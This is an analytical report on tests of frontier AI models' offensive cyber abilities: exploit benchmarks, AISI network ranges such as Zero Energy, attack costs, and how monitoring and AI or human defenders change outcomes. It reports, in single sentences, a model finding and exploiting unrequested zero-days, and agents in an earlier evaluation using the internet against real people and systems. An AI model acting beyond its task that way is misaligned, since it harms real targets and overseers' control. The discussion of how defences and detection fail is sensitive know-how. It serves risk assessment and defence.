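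Familiarity with the old flaws probably explains part of these large drops, but the new flaws may also be harder. Either way, 39% is a better guide than 100% to how Astra would do with a newly disclosed flaw. Both scores come from a version of Astra with looser safeguards than ordinary users get. During the test, Astra found two zero-days in V8 that nobody had asked it to look for, and used them in an exploit.

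That accident matters because ExploitBench does not otherwise test discovery. The model receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, also starts from known flaws, with 898 from V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. In its standard version, models have two hours and the testers switch off some of the software's protections. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, it reached the goal by a different route.

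### Whole products with no planted flaws

FrontierCyber, the test that Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra, covers both discovery and exploitation. An agent gets a real product, such as an up-to-date phone, a database or a router, and a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but no suggested route. Irregular hides a secret value that only a successful attack can reveal, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's work. Some challenges test exploitation alone by using old versions of software with publicly known flaws, so a model can solve a challenge without finding a zero-day.

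GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty before the runs. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges.

Unexpectedly, Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's scores even rise slightly with difficulty. Irregular predicts difficulty from factors such as how much scrutiny a product has had and how strong its protections are, but these are evidently poor guides to what a model will find difficult below the Elite level. The overall improvement from Sol to Astra is therefore more informative than the score in any one band.

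Irregular ran the evaluation with OpenAI and thanks the company in its report, so the test was not wholly independent. However, the hidden values make it hard to overstate a model's performance, and a result of no Elite solutions would not help OpenAI's advertising.

Some of the successes would help an attacker more than others. Astra found a flaw in the latest release of a widely used database that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. If an intruder could reach such a database at Harrow Pumps, that flaw alone could be enough to take the data. Astra also found a phone flaw that let an app that was only allowed to read text messages change or delete them, but the attacker would first need the victim to install the app and grant it that access.

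The browser case fell in between. Astra found a flaw in the engine that runs web pages' code and used it to run its own code inside the browser, but the challenge had the browser's sandbox switched off. With the sandbox on, an attacker who lured a Harrow employee to a malicious page would have controlled only one browser tab. To read the employee's files, the attacker would have needed another flaw to get out of the sandbox, and an exploit for it that worked from inside that tab. Exploits that earn a perfect score on ExploitBench would also leave an attacker confined to the tab, because the sandbox it tests is a separate one inside V8.

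AI has also found a sandbox escape, the 13-year-old flaw in Chrome, which would have let an attacker in control of a tab trick the browser into reading local files. In OpenAI's in-house browser test, Astra went all the way from a web page to running commands on the computer. Irregular also reports that an earlier model chained several flaws on a phone to reach private information. So models can, at least sometimes, chain exploits without a person directing each step. Nobody has published a success rate for complete chains against fully protected products, which would be the most useful figure.

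### What a usable exploit costs

Suppose that each attempt by an agent costs *c* and has a chance *r* of producing a report. Checking a report costs *v*, and a share *g* of the reports turns out to be usable. An attempt then costs *c + r·v* on average, including the checking, and yields *r·g* usable exploits. The cost of one usable exploit is therefore

(*c* + *r·v*) / (*r·g*)

The following numbers are illustrative. If an attempt costs $100, half of attempts produce a report, each report costs $400 to check, and one report in five is usable, then a usable exploit costs $3,000 on average, with $1,000 spent on searching and $2,000 on checking. Cutting the cost of a check to $10 would reduce the total to $1,050, while making the search free would reduce it only to $2,000.

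With these numbers, a cheap and reliable way to tell good reports from bad would help the user more than a cheaper model would. More accurate reports would also help, because the original $3,000 would fall to $1,500 if two reports in five were usable instead of one in five.

Attackers can often check their results with less effort than defenders can. They can run an exploit against their own copy of the software and see whether it works, which is roughly what ExploitBench does automatically. The check is even simpler for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, because the attacker only has to see whether the money moved. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after the model's training data ended. In simulation, it found a way to rob all 12, taking $35 million in total.

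Maintainers have to decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability at all, how serious it is and what else a fix might break, and no such test can answer those questions. They also have to deal with every report, while an attacker can discard thousands of doubtful findings and keep the one that works. Glasswing's long queue is therefore mostly a problem for defenders, and gives little reason to think that attackers with a similar model would face the same delay.

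The formula leaves out some of attackers' costs. If attacking a browser takes two exploits, the illustrative $3,000 becomes $6,000, plus the work of making them work together. Exploits also stop being useful sooner when many people are searching the same code. VulnCheck found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker saving one of them for later would have lost it. Still, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for each of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, including those already public. If real costs were close to the illustrative ones, writing such exploits would pay well even for people who never attack anyone.

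## Do results on weakly defended test networks carry over to hardened ones?

A working exploit gets an attacker into one product. To take over a company, the attacker must also work out which servers matter, obtain accounts with access to them, and get past the company's defences. AISI measures this ability with simulated networks, and it started with weakly defended ones. At first, success on those did not carry over to a hardened network. Two other models had already beaten AISI's weakly defended network when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, but Sol failed every attempt on the hardened one. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, beat the hardened network in every run that finished.

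### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI used to rely on public capture-the-flag puzzles, but by early 2025 it was replacing them with its own cyber ranges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and hardly represented defenders' monitoring. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

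AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The builders planted a chain of weaknesses, each leading to the next, so AISI can measure how far a model gets.

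In the April test, Mythos Preview was the first model to get through the whole network, completing all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs raised Mythos Preview's average. Its other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

Some of those seven runs might have succeeded with more tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million per run. Models kept getting further as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A score on this range therefore depends partly on the token limit, and the newest models gain the most from a higher one.

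Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure is weak evidence of how the model would handle industrial machinery.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from further along in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain part of Mythos Preview's rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the first solutions of Cooling Tower suggest a real improvement. AISI points out that capability can jump like this without a new model release.

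Neither network had defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also expected ranges without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart, which happened within months.

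### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI measures the pace of progress with a separate set of smaller tasks, such as breaking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. It has timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

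In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. The first rate would nearly triple the horizon in a year, and the second would increase it nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken almost two years. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour time horizon, but progress had clearly sped up.

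AISI could not say by how much, because it had run out of hard tasks; the longest was 12 hours. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges, to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Even so, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

The human times are uncertain, especially for those six tasks, and the trend is based on a small number of models. But leaving out any one model still gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. It seems safe to say that the doubling time is months rather than years.

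None of this shows that a model can take over a hardened network. A 12-hour task in this set is a self-contained problem that the tester knows how to solve. There may be no way to take over a well-protected company's network, or there may be one that nobody has found.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next test, Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. An attacker would be after the same sort of thing as at Harrow Pumps. The builders did threat modelling, working out in advance who might attack, what they would want and how they might get it. Experts then reviewed the security design. Constantin reports that AISI worked with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

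The builders did not plant a route. In The Last Ones, a model that hit a dead end could be sure that a way forward existed somewhere. In Zero Energy there was no such guarantee, and AISI expected the range to hold out for much longer than it did. These were the results the first time AISI used it:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
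| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. By these medians, both Astra models cost about $10 or $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The $50 figure in the headlines comes from its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. Its median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Thesis9 also warns against the claim, made in some of the coverage, that the model did in five hours what took people five months, because the people were building the network rather than attacking it.

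GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is surprising because GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the same company, had already finished The Last Ones, so Sol could probably have done so too. Sol was also good at the separate skills, averaging 94% on Irregular's short exercises in attacking networks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Sol never completed the full attack, while Astra did every time.

Part of the reason may be that small error rates add up over a long attack. If an attack takes 20 steps and any mistake ends it, an agent that gets each step right 94% of the time would finish only 29% of its attempts. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so in that respect the calculation underestimates Sol's chances. Yet Sol never succeeded, though even by this calculation it sometimes should have. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have got it through. The other likely reason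 is that the two Astra models did something that AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

### What AISI means by "original and experimental security research"

AISI uses this phrase for the way both Astra models worked. They treated the network as an open problem, formed hypotheses about where it might be weak, tested them, and built or repaired tools when existing ones were not enough. Earlier models in AISI's ranges had mostly applied known techniques.

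At Harrow Pumps, known techniques would be enough, because an agent could check for common mistakes (old software, passwords in scripts, accounts with too many rights) and find one of each. On a hardened network, it would find none. A skilled human attacker would then look at how the parts of the network interact. They might guess that two systems have different lists of administrators, write a small program to check, discover that the guess was wrong, and use the result to make a better one. This work can take days, and most of the guesses don't lead to a way in.

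AISI says that the models identified attack paths "that we did not intentionally place". The people who specified, built and reviewed the network knew much more about security than most companies' IT staff do, but they still left at least one way to take it over.

This is the best reason to think the result would carry over to real hardened networks. A company that follows the same good practice has probably made similar oversights, and more during years of staff changes, mergers and hurried repairs. But nobody had attacked Zero Energy before. A mature organisation has often paid penetration testers to attack its network every year and fixed what they found, so it may have removed the kind of mistake that a brand-new network still contains. Twelve wins out of twelve cannot settle this, because all twelve were against the same network.

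AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, particularly the criterion of devising and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The Last Ones could not have provided that support, because someone other than the model had devised the strategy and built it into the range.

### The conditions of the test

The test was easier for the models than a real attack would be. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so they never refused a step. The network had automated security controls but no response team, so an agent could work for 15 hours, or 42, without anyone disconnecting it.

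A misconfiguration also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. They were roughly in the position of someone who has plugged a laptop into a network socket in one of Harrow's meeting rooms and can reach the servers. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, where a test begins as though the attacker already has a foothold.

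Neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones measured first access, because both begin with the attacker inside the network. In one way, this makes them easier to compare. It also matters less than it might seem for the organisations that AISI wants to warn. Attackers can get in by many routes that hardening barely affects, such as deceiving an employee or buying access from another criminal, and security teams often plan on the assumption that somebody will. But the result does not show that Astra could break into a hardened company from the internet. AISI plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, to measure the two abilities separately.

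The lack of internet access made the test harder. A real attacker can look up a product's manual, read about recently published flaws and download tools. The models had only their training and what the test gave them, which may partly explain why they built so many tools themselves. AISI had tightened internet access across its cyber tests by October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in an earlier evaluation had used the internet to act against real people and systems.

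Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, which could have made it easier or harder to break into. An agent has less to search, but there are also fewer places where somebody might have made a mistake. Zero Energy also has no real users, so the models couldn't deceive employees, which is one of the most common ways to break in.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than this test could show. That is fair for ability in this environment, since a model that succeeds in every run might also have succeeded on a harder network. But the result is not a minimum for real attacks, where a response team could push the success rate well below 100%.

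AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far. Anthropic's or Google's best models might also get through, and AISI plans to test models from other companies. AISI says it cannot tell precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Going by release dates, the first model that could take over the hardened network came about five months after the first that could finish the weakly defended one. AISI says it has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upwards this year.

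### Why other tests give lower scores

AI agents look far less capable on the main open benchmark of this kind. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and agent software on two sets of targets. The first contained 15 real web applications with 110 flaws in total, of which 18 were zero-days, 56 were already public and 36 were planted. The second contained eight company-like networks with 156 machines, where the agent had a way in and had to take over as much as it could.

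GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best. On average it exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. No other system scored above about 15% on either measure. The same model had taken over all of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so the model's age cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

Time is probably the largest part of the difference. Liu and colleagues stopped each network run after two hours or 500 steps, whichever came first. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so with a two-hour limit AISI would have reported that no model could take over the network. Researchers have good reasons to set short limits when they test many systems several times each, but an attacker could leave an agent running over a weekend.

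The agents also wasted much of their effort on decoys, which made up 113 of the networks' 156 machines. An experienced tester would have ranked the machines by how exposed they were and what they might lead to. On one network, the agents took over the company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have taken them further. At Harrow, the equivalent would be capturing the server that runs the nightly backup and never opening the script that contains the password.

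In the web applications, the agents mostly stayed near the front page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting address, but only 11% of those six away. Telling it which pages had flaws, and of what type, raised its overall score to 33.0%. Inside the networks, a map and details of the weaknesses raised its score to 46.3%. Even with this help, it failed more than half of the tasks, so it had difficulties beyond finding the right place to attack.

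GPT-5.5's results also varied a lot between attempts. In one network, it attacked a vulnerable server with a standard tool and failed, but in another attempt on the same server it wrote its own exploit and got in. If a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, its score inside the networks rises from 31.7% to 43.9%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again.

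That home-made exploit also gives context for AISI's observation about original research, since it shows that models were already building their own tools before Astra. Liu and colleagues even report that some of the systems found previously unknown flaws outside the benchmark. But the earlier models did this only some of the time, and then lost track of what they were doing. Both Astra models sustained this work long enough to take over a network in every completed run.

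A test of single servers can produce a much higher success rate without the agents being more skilled. In June, Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reported on a trial of 19 models against 300 servers in a controlled setting. The agents had no knowledge specific to their targets, and the best success rate was 69.3%. Tech Times points out that this is not a real-world breach rate. If real servers were as easy to break into, a tool with that success rate would be very useful to a criminal who will rob anybody, but a spy who wants the designs from one particular company gains nothing from breaking into others.

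The agent framework matters too. On Booz Allen's index, adding a framework raised Claude Sonnet 5 from one of the weaker models to a rival of Claude Mythos. A low score for a model tested without a framework is therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could do with that model and a good framework. The top of the index matches AISI's results, since GPT-6 Astra got full marks on Booz Allen's network as well.

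Agents also look less capable in the older research. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies. The review found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. A session is a login that is still open, and a route is the series of machines through which the attacker reaches a target. Late in an intrusion, an attacker needs all three at once. An agent at Harrow might find the backup password in the morning, use it on one server, and by the afternoon have forgotten which account it belonged to. It would then have to start again or, worse, try the password everywhere.

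This is the same weakness that Irregular described in late 2025 and that kept GPT-5.5 from using the wiki. A review of 111 studies can only cover past work, and much of that work must concern models weaker than Astra. The Zero Energy results show that the weakness is no longer enough to stop the best models on a small network, but not that it has gone. Median runs took much longer than the fastest one, so a typical run probably included many wrong turns and repeated work, which the models had enough time and money to overcome.

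### "Hardened" and "fully hardened"

AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network in every completed run, but Irregular reports that the same model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". A newer model or a different company's model therefore cannot explain the difference.

Irregular and AISI used different kinds of target. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of real products, the target is one piece of software or hardware, and "fully hardened" most naturally refers to the most scrutinised and best protected ones, none of which Astra broke. AISI's target was a network that followed many standard defensive practices, which is a lower bar than full hardening. The network also had no response team, and its builders had made a mistake in setting it up, so on a strict reading it was not fully hardened.

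It makes sense that the network is easier, because an attacker can avoid the strongest product and look for a weak connection between two others. A model could therefore fail against each of Irregular's hardest products and still take over a company that uses all of them.

OpenAI's two criteria for "Critical" both use the word "hardened" without saying how well defended a target has to be. Irregular's result is a reason to doubt that Astra meets the criterion about zero-day exploits if "hardened" is read strictly, while Zero Energy is evidence that Astra meets the criterion about end-to-end attacks. Meeting either criterion is enough for a "Critical" rating, so AISI can support the rating without contradicting Irregular.

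A less obvious mismatch between the two sets of results is harder to explain. GPT-6 Astra averaged only 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long operations, yet it never failed a completed run on AISI's Zero Energy network. CyScenarioBench is much closer to what AISI measures than an attack on a phone or a database is. Different time limits might account for some of the gap. But Irregular used ten scenarios while AISI used one network, and Astra's success rate evidently varies a lot between scenarios, including one it never solved. If Zero Energy had happened to pose the same kind of difficulty as that scenario, it might still be unbeaten.

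## What changes when defenders watch and respond?

Monitoring may explain part of that mismatch. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated networks with monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some easier to trick than others. On Zero Energy, nobody responded to the intrusion. Astra's 59% averages over every kind of difficulty in Irregular's scenarios, so it doesn't show how many of the failures came from monitoring.

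Hardening and monitoring stop intruders in different ways. Hardening leaves fewer moves that work, but if nobody is watching, the attacker loses only time when a move fails. The Astra models could spend hours on wrong guesses because they needed only one route to work. On a monitored network, even a successful move can end the attack. Suppose Harrow Pumps had a response team, and an analyst saw the nightly backup account log in to a dozen servers mid-afternoon. The analyst could disable the account, disconnect the machines it had accessed and look for the intruder's way in. The intruder would lose the foothold, the password and several hours of work at once.

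### How small risks add up

The Last Ones takes 32 steps. Suppose each step independently has a chance *q* of drawing a response that ends the attack. An attacker who makes no mistakes then completes all 32 with probability (1 − *q*)³².

| Chance of an effective response per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | over 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 88% |
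| 10% | 3% | 29% |

A team can therefore protect a network without being good at catching any single step. If its sensors detect half of the steps, its analysts look into one in five of the resulting alerts, and they act in time on half of those, *q* is 5% and about four attacks in five fail.

Real attacks differ from the assumptions behind these figures, sometimes in the attacker's favour and sometimes in the defender's. Analysts ignore many alerts because they receive too many to investigate. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security operations centres whose analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts came from true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Such a team could have excellent sensors and still have a *q* close to zero.

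The steps aren't independent either. Suppose a team is alert during the day, with a *q* of 10%, and absent at night, when *q* is zero. The average is 5%, and a constant *q* of 5% would let 19% of attacks through. But if each attack fits into one day or one night, and half of them happen at night, 52% succeed. An attacker who knows the team's hours would succeed more often by attacking at night.

Attackers can also return, which is why the table has a third column. Its figures hold only if the defenders learn nothing from the first nine attempts. A competent team would change passwords and close the way in, so *q* should rise each time. But retrying is cheap for an AI agent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, ten attempts would come to about $1,700 in computing.

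Speed may matter most. Suppose a response team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder in each hour of the attack. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, 42.6 hours, would finish without being caught 11% of the time. That would rise to 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 76% at its fastest time. The newer model would gain this advantage without being any stealthier, although an agent that works faster might also set off more alerts per hour.

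### AI defenders on simulated networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI attacker, using Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defenders could add firewall rules, change passwords, stop programs and cut off machines. According to the paper's summary, the defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, and stopped it completely on several networks.

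Some of the runs took place on two fairly small networks, with a limit of one hour:

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags taken | 4 of 6 | none |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags taken | 18 to 21 of 30 | none |

The summary's range leaves out the middle column. A defender on one machine achieved little because the attacker could use another machine with the same flaw. The larger network had ten equally vulnerable web servers, so protecting one left the other nine exposed.

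The zeros in the last column also need careful reading. On the 30-machine network, the defenders set firewall rules that made every server unreachable. Harrow could keep out any hacker that way, but it would also keep out its customers and staff. On the smaller network, one defender with access to everything secured all six machines within three minutes, at a cost of less than $3. The attacker had needed 29 minutes to take its first flag when there was no defence, so the defender hardly had to respond to an attack.

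The researchers also used two larger ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs military and corporate exercises. The enterprise range imitates a technology company with about 20 machines. In just over four hours without a defender, Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 machines it found. Default and reused passwords were enough, so it exploited no software flaws.

Against a defender that also ran on Opus 4.6, the attack took 12 hours and captured 6 machines, 55% of the original 11. The attacker still gained control of the domain. The defender had changed every domain password but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which recorded the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker logged in to that system and read them.

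The researchers then tried a smaller defender model, alias2-mini, on the same range. The attacker again took over 11 machines, in about the same time as with no defender. The 0–55% range also excludes this result.

The study's best example of detection and response working as they should comes from the military range, which imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. With no defender, Opus 4.6 took about 48 hours of work over several sessions to capture everything. Against the Opus defender, it captured nothing. The defender detected the attack from its alerts after 32 minutes and had finished blocking it by the 48th minute. The attacker spent six more hours trying to get round the block.

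However, the attacker also scored zero on this range when alias2-mini was defending, even though alias2-mini set firewall rules on its own machine by mistake and monitored the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place before the defender arrived, kept the attacker out. They presumably helped the Opus defender too.

The defended sessions were also much shorter than 48 hours. The researchers stopped one after about seven hours and the other after about five, when the attacker had no new approaches left to try. In undefended sessions lasting 4 to 11 hours, the attacker had captured only three to eight machines. Compared with those sessions, the defenders still made a real difference, but a much smaller one.

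### What separated the two ranges

In the follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used the same two ranges. They told Opus 4.6 to imitate five advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, patient hacking groups usually backed by a government, in this case Russia, China or North Korea. They ran each one against both defender models on both ranges. All 10 runs on the enterprise range ended in compromise, with 2 to 12 machines lost. All 10 on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

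The split depends a little on how the researchers labelled the runs. They counted one enterprise run as a compromise although the attacker captured only two firewalls. In one military run the attacker also captured two machines, but they counted it as a defence because this happened after the defender's session had ended. The overall difference is still far too large for labelling to explain.

Balassone and colleagues mostly credit the networks' layout. The military range was segmented, with gateways that confined attackers to its outer servers. The enterprise range was flat, so an intruder with one foothold could reach almost everything.

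The attacker also benefited from default passwords, which were still set on the enterprise range's firewalls and security tools. In 8 of the 10 runs there, the attacker used one to take over the defenders' software for managing computers, then sent commands through it with full administrator rights. Monitoring tools are useful to an intruder because they need deep access to every machine. The Opus defender changed more passwords before the attack than alias2-mini did, and lost an average of 4.6 machines, compared with 9.8 for alias2-mini.

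Two ranges are too few to separate these causes. The obvious next experiment would be to test the enterprise range with only segmentation added, then with only the passwords changed.

Quick detection made surprisingly little difference. In one enterprise run, alias2-mini detected the attacker after eight minutes and still lost all 12 machines, including its own. In a military run, the same model never detected an attacker that made more than 80,000 password guesses, and it lost nothing. An alert adds to *q* only if the defender then responds effectively. Some defenders made things worse. One caused five incidents by hardening machines too aggressively, and another left a password in plain text, which the attacker found.

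In both studies, the defenders on these two ranges had a 30-minute head start. A real company has had years to prepare, but it may have an intruder inside before anyone starts looking, and neither study tested that. The follow-up also ran each combination of attacker, defender and range only once, so differences between individual runs could be luck.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and sells AI security agents. They declare no competing interests in the follow-up. But they conclude that segmentation protects a network better than an AI defender responding in real time, which does little to promote AI defenders.

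The age of the attacking model is a bigger limitation. Opus 4.6 completed only half of The Last Ones on average, and it attacked the military range mainly by guessing huge numbers of passwords. It also didn't use the usual methods of hiding, even when imitating groups known for their stealth. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in widely used server software, so the military range's strong passwords might not delay it for long. Segmentation might work better, but Zero Energy shows that Astra can find routes a network's builders overlooked.

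### Tests with a commercial security product

Both studies relied on open-source monitoring tools, while many large companies buy commercial products with automatic responses built in. Prinos and Brush tested one of these, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a laboratory network of eight machines. They attacked it with NodeZero, an automated penetration tester made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Between attacks, an AI agent chose which of Defender's protections to switch on. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in some trials and on a small security model from Cisco in others.

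The protections the AI agents chose accounted for about 1% of all recorded blocks, and the automatic response of Microsoft's security product accounted for the rest. Anyone who looked only at the total would have credited the agents with blocks made by Microsoft's product. The same problem could arise in any test that adds an AI defender to a network with modern security software.

The automatic response also varied a lot. On 18 May it made 111 blocks during an attack. Two days later, on the same network with the same settings, it made 991. Nearly all of its actions were against the first user account the attacker had taken over, and it left alone the other accounts the attacker used. If the attacker had started somewhere else, the results might have been quite different.

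The product's records were a poor guide to how well it worked. One rule, meant to stop programs from stealing passwords out of a computer's memory, fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to do this. The rule had mostly reacted to ordinary Windows processes, so it would be misleading to calculate a 15% success rate from those counts. The records can also undercount what the product stopped, because it reports some repeated events only once an hour. Prinos and Brush recommend checking the defender's records against the attacker's own log of what failed.

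Some early attacks failed almost completely because alerts left over from previous runs had raised the machines' risk scores. The product responded by locking accounts, isolating machines and stopping NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move through the network. The researchers then began clearing old alerts between runs so that the attacks would get far enough to measure.

This was sensible for the experiment, but an attacker who returned to Harrow the day after a failed attempt would face the uncleared version. Tests that reset the network before every run therefore make repeated attempts look easier than they are. The early failures also show that software can sometimes stop an automated attack without an analyst. But NodeZero's failures are weak evidence about Astra, which might detect that an account had stopped working and find another.

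### How well AI attackers avoid detection

Irregular's short exercises provide the clearest evidence that the newest models are weak at evasion. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in attacking networks and in vulnerability research and exploitation, where it scored 100% against Sol's 85%. In evasion, the two were almost level, at 52% and 51%.

One possible reason is that models get less feedback on stealth. An intruder who has not been stopped cannot tell whether the defenders have missed the attack or are still deciding what to do. If so, attackers face their own version of the problem Chismon describes for defenders.

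The score may also reflect the test more than the models' ability. The test has only 22 exercises across all three subjects, so a few very difficult ones could lower the evasion average. Getting past a particular defence in a short exercise is also a different skill from staying unnoticed for 15 hours.

Liu and colleagues found that earlier models had some ability to alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. An agent that sometimes succeeds at this may be able to keep trying until it works, provided that its failed attempts don't prompt an analyst to investigate the machine.

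How easily defenders can detect an agent depends heavily on their tools. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to attack a copy of the institute's cloud platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials.

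A company with only the basic system would have had a *q* of zero for those attacks, however good its analysts were. The more advanced system gave analysts a chance to act, but the exercise did not test whether they would have done so in time.

### People and models as defenders

AI might help defenders handle the volume of alerts, but models have done badly when left to find attacks on their own. Simbian, a security vendor, gave 11 models realistic Windows logs and asked them to find the traces of an attack. Jacobs reports in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* that none passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2%, often because they treated the task as finished too early.

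Simbian concludes that models need specialised software around them. As a vendor, it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible given how much agent frameworks help attackers. The models it tested are now several generations old.

The 46% is more encouraging for defenders than it sounds, because detecting an intruder takes only one reliable sign, while reconstructing a whole intrusion takes most of the evidence. If an attack left ten independent traces and a model had a 46% chance of spotting each, it would miss all ten about once in 500 attacks. Real traces are not independent, however, and the model would also have to avoid raising the alarm over ordinary work.

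People still had the advantage on false alarms in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked a simulated network of 37 machines for two hours at a time, while software imitated employees doing their normal work. The defender could shut down or isolate machines, and the researchers counted the disruption this caused as well as the damage from the attack.

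A simple rule-based defender blocked the attacker effectively but acted on every alert, so it disrupted a lot of legitimate work. Agents trained by trial and error in a simulator did better overall. Five people with experience of analysing logs had the best overall score, mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms. The defenders in the earlier study who made all 30 servers unreachable would have scored very badly on this measure.

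These human defenders faced an automated attack tool that did not use a language model. Opus 4.6 faced AI defenders, and the Astra models took over Zero Energy with nobody responding. None of these experiments tested the newest models against a human response team, and the success rates on Zero Energy can't be used to predict how they would do against one.

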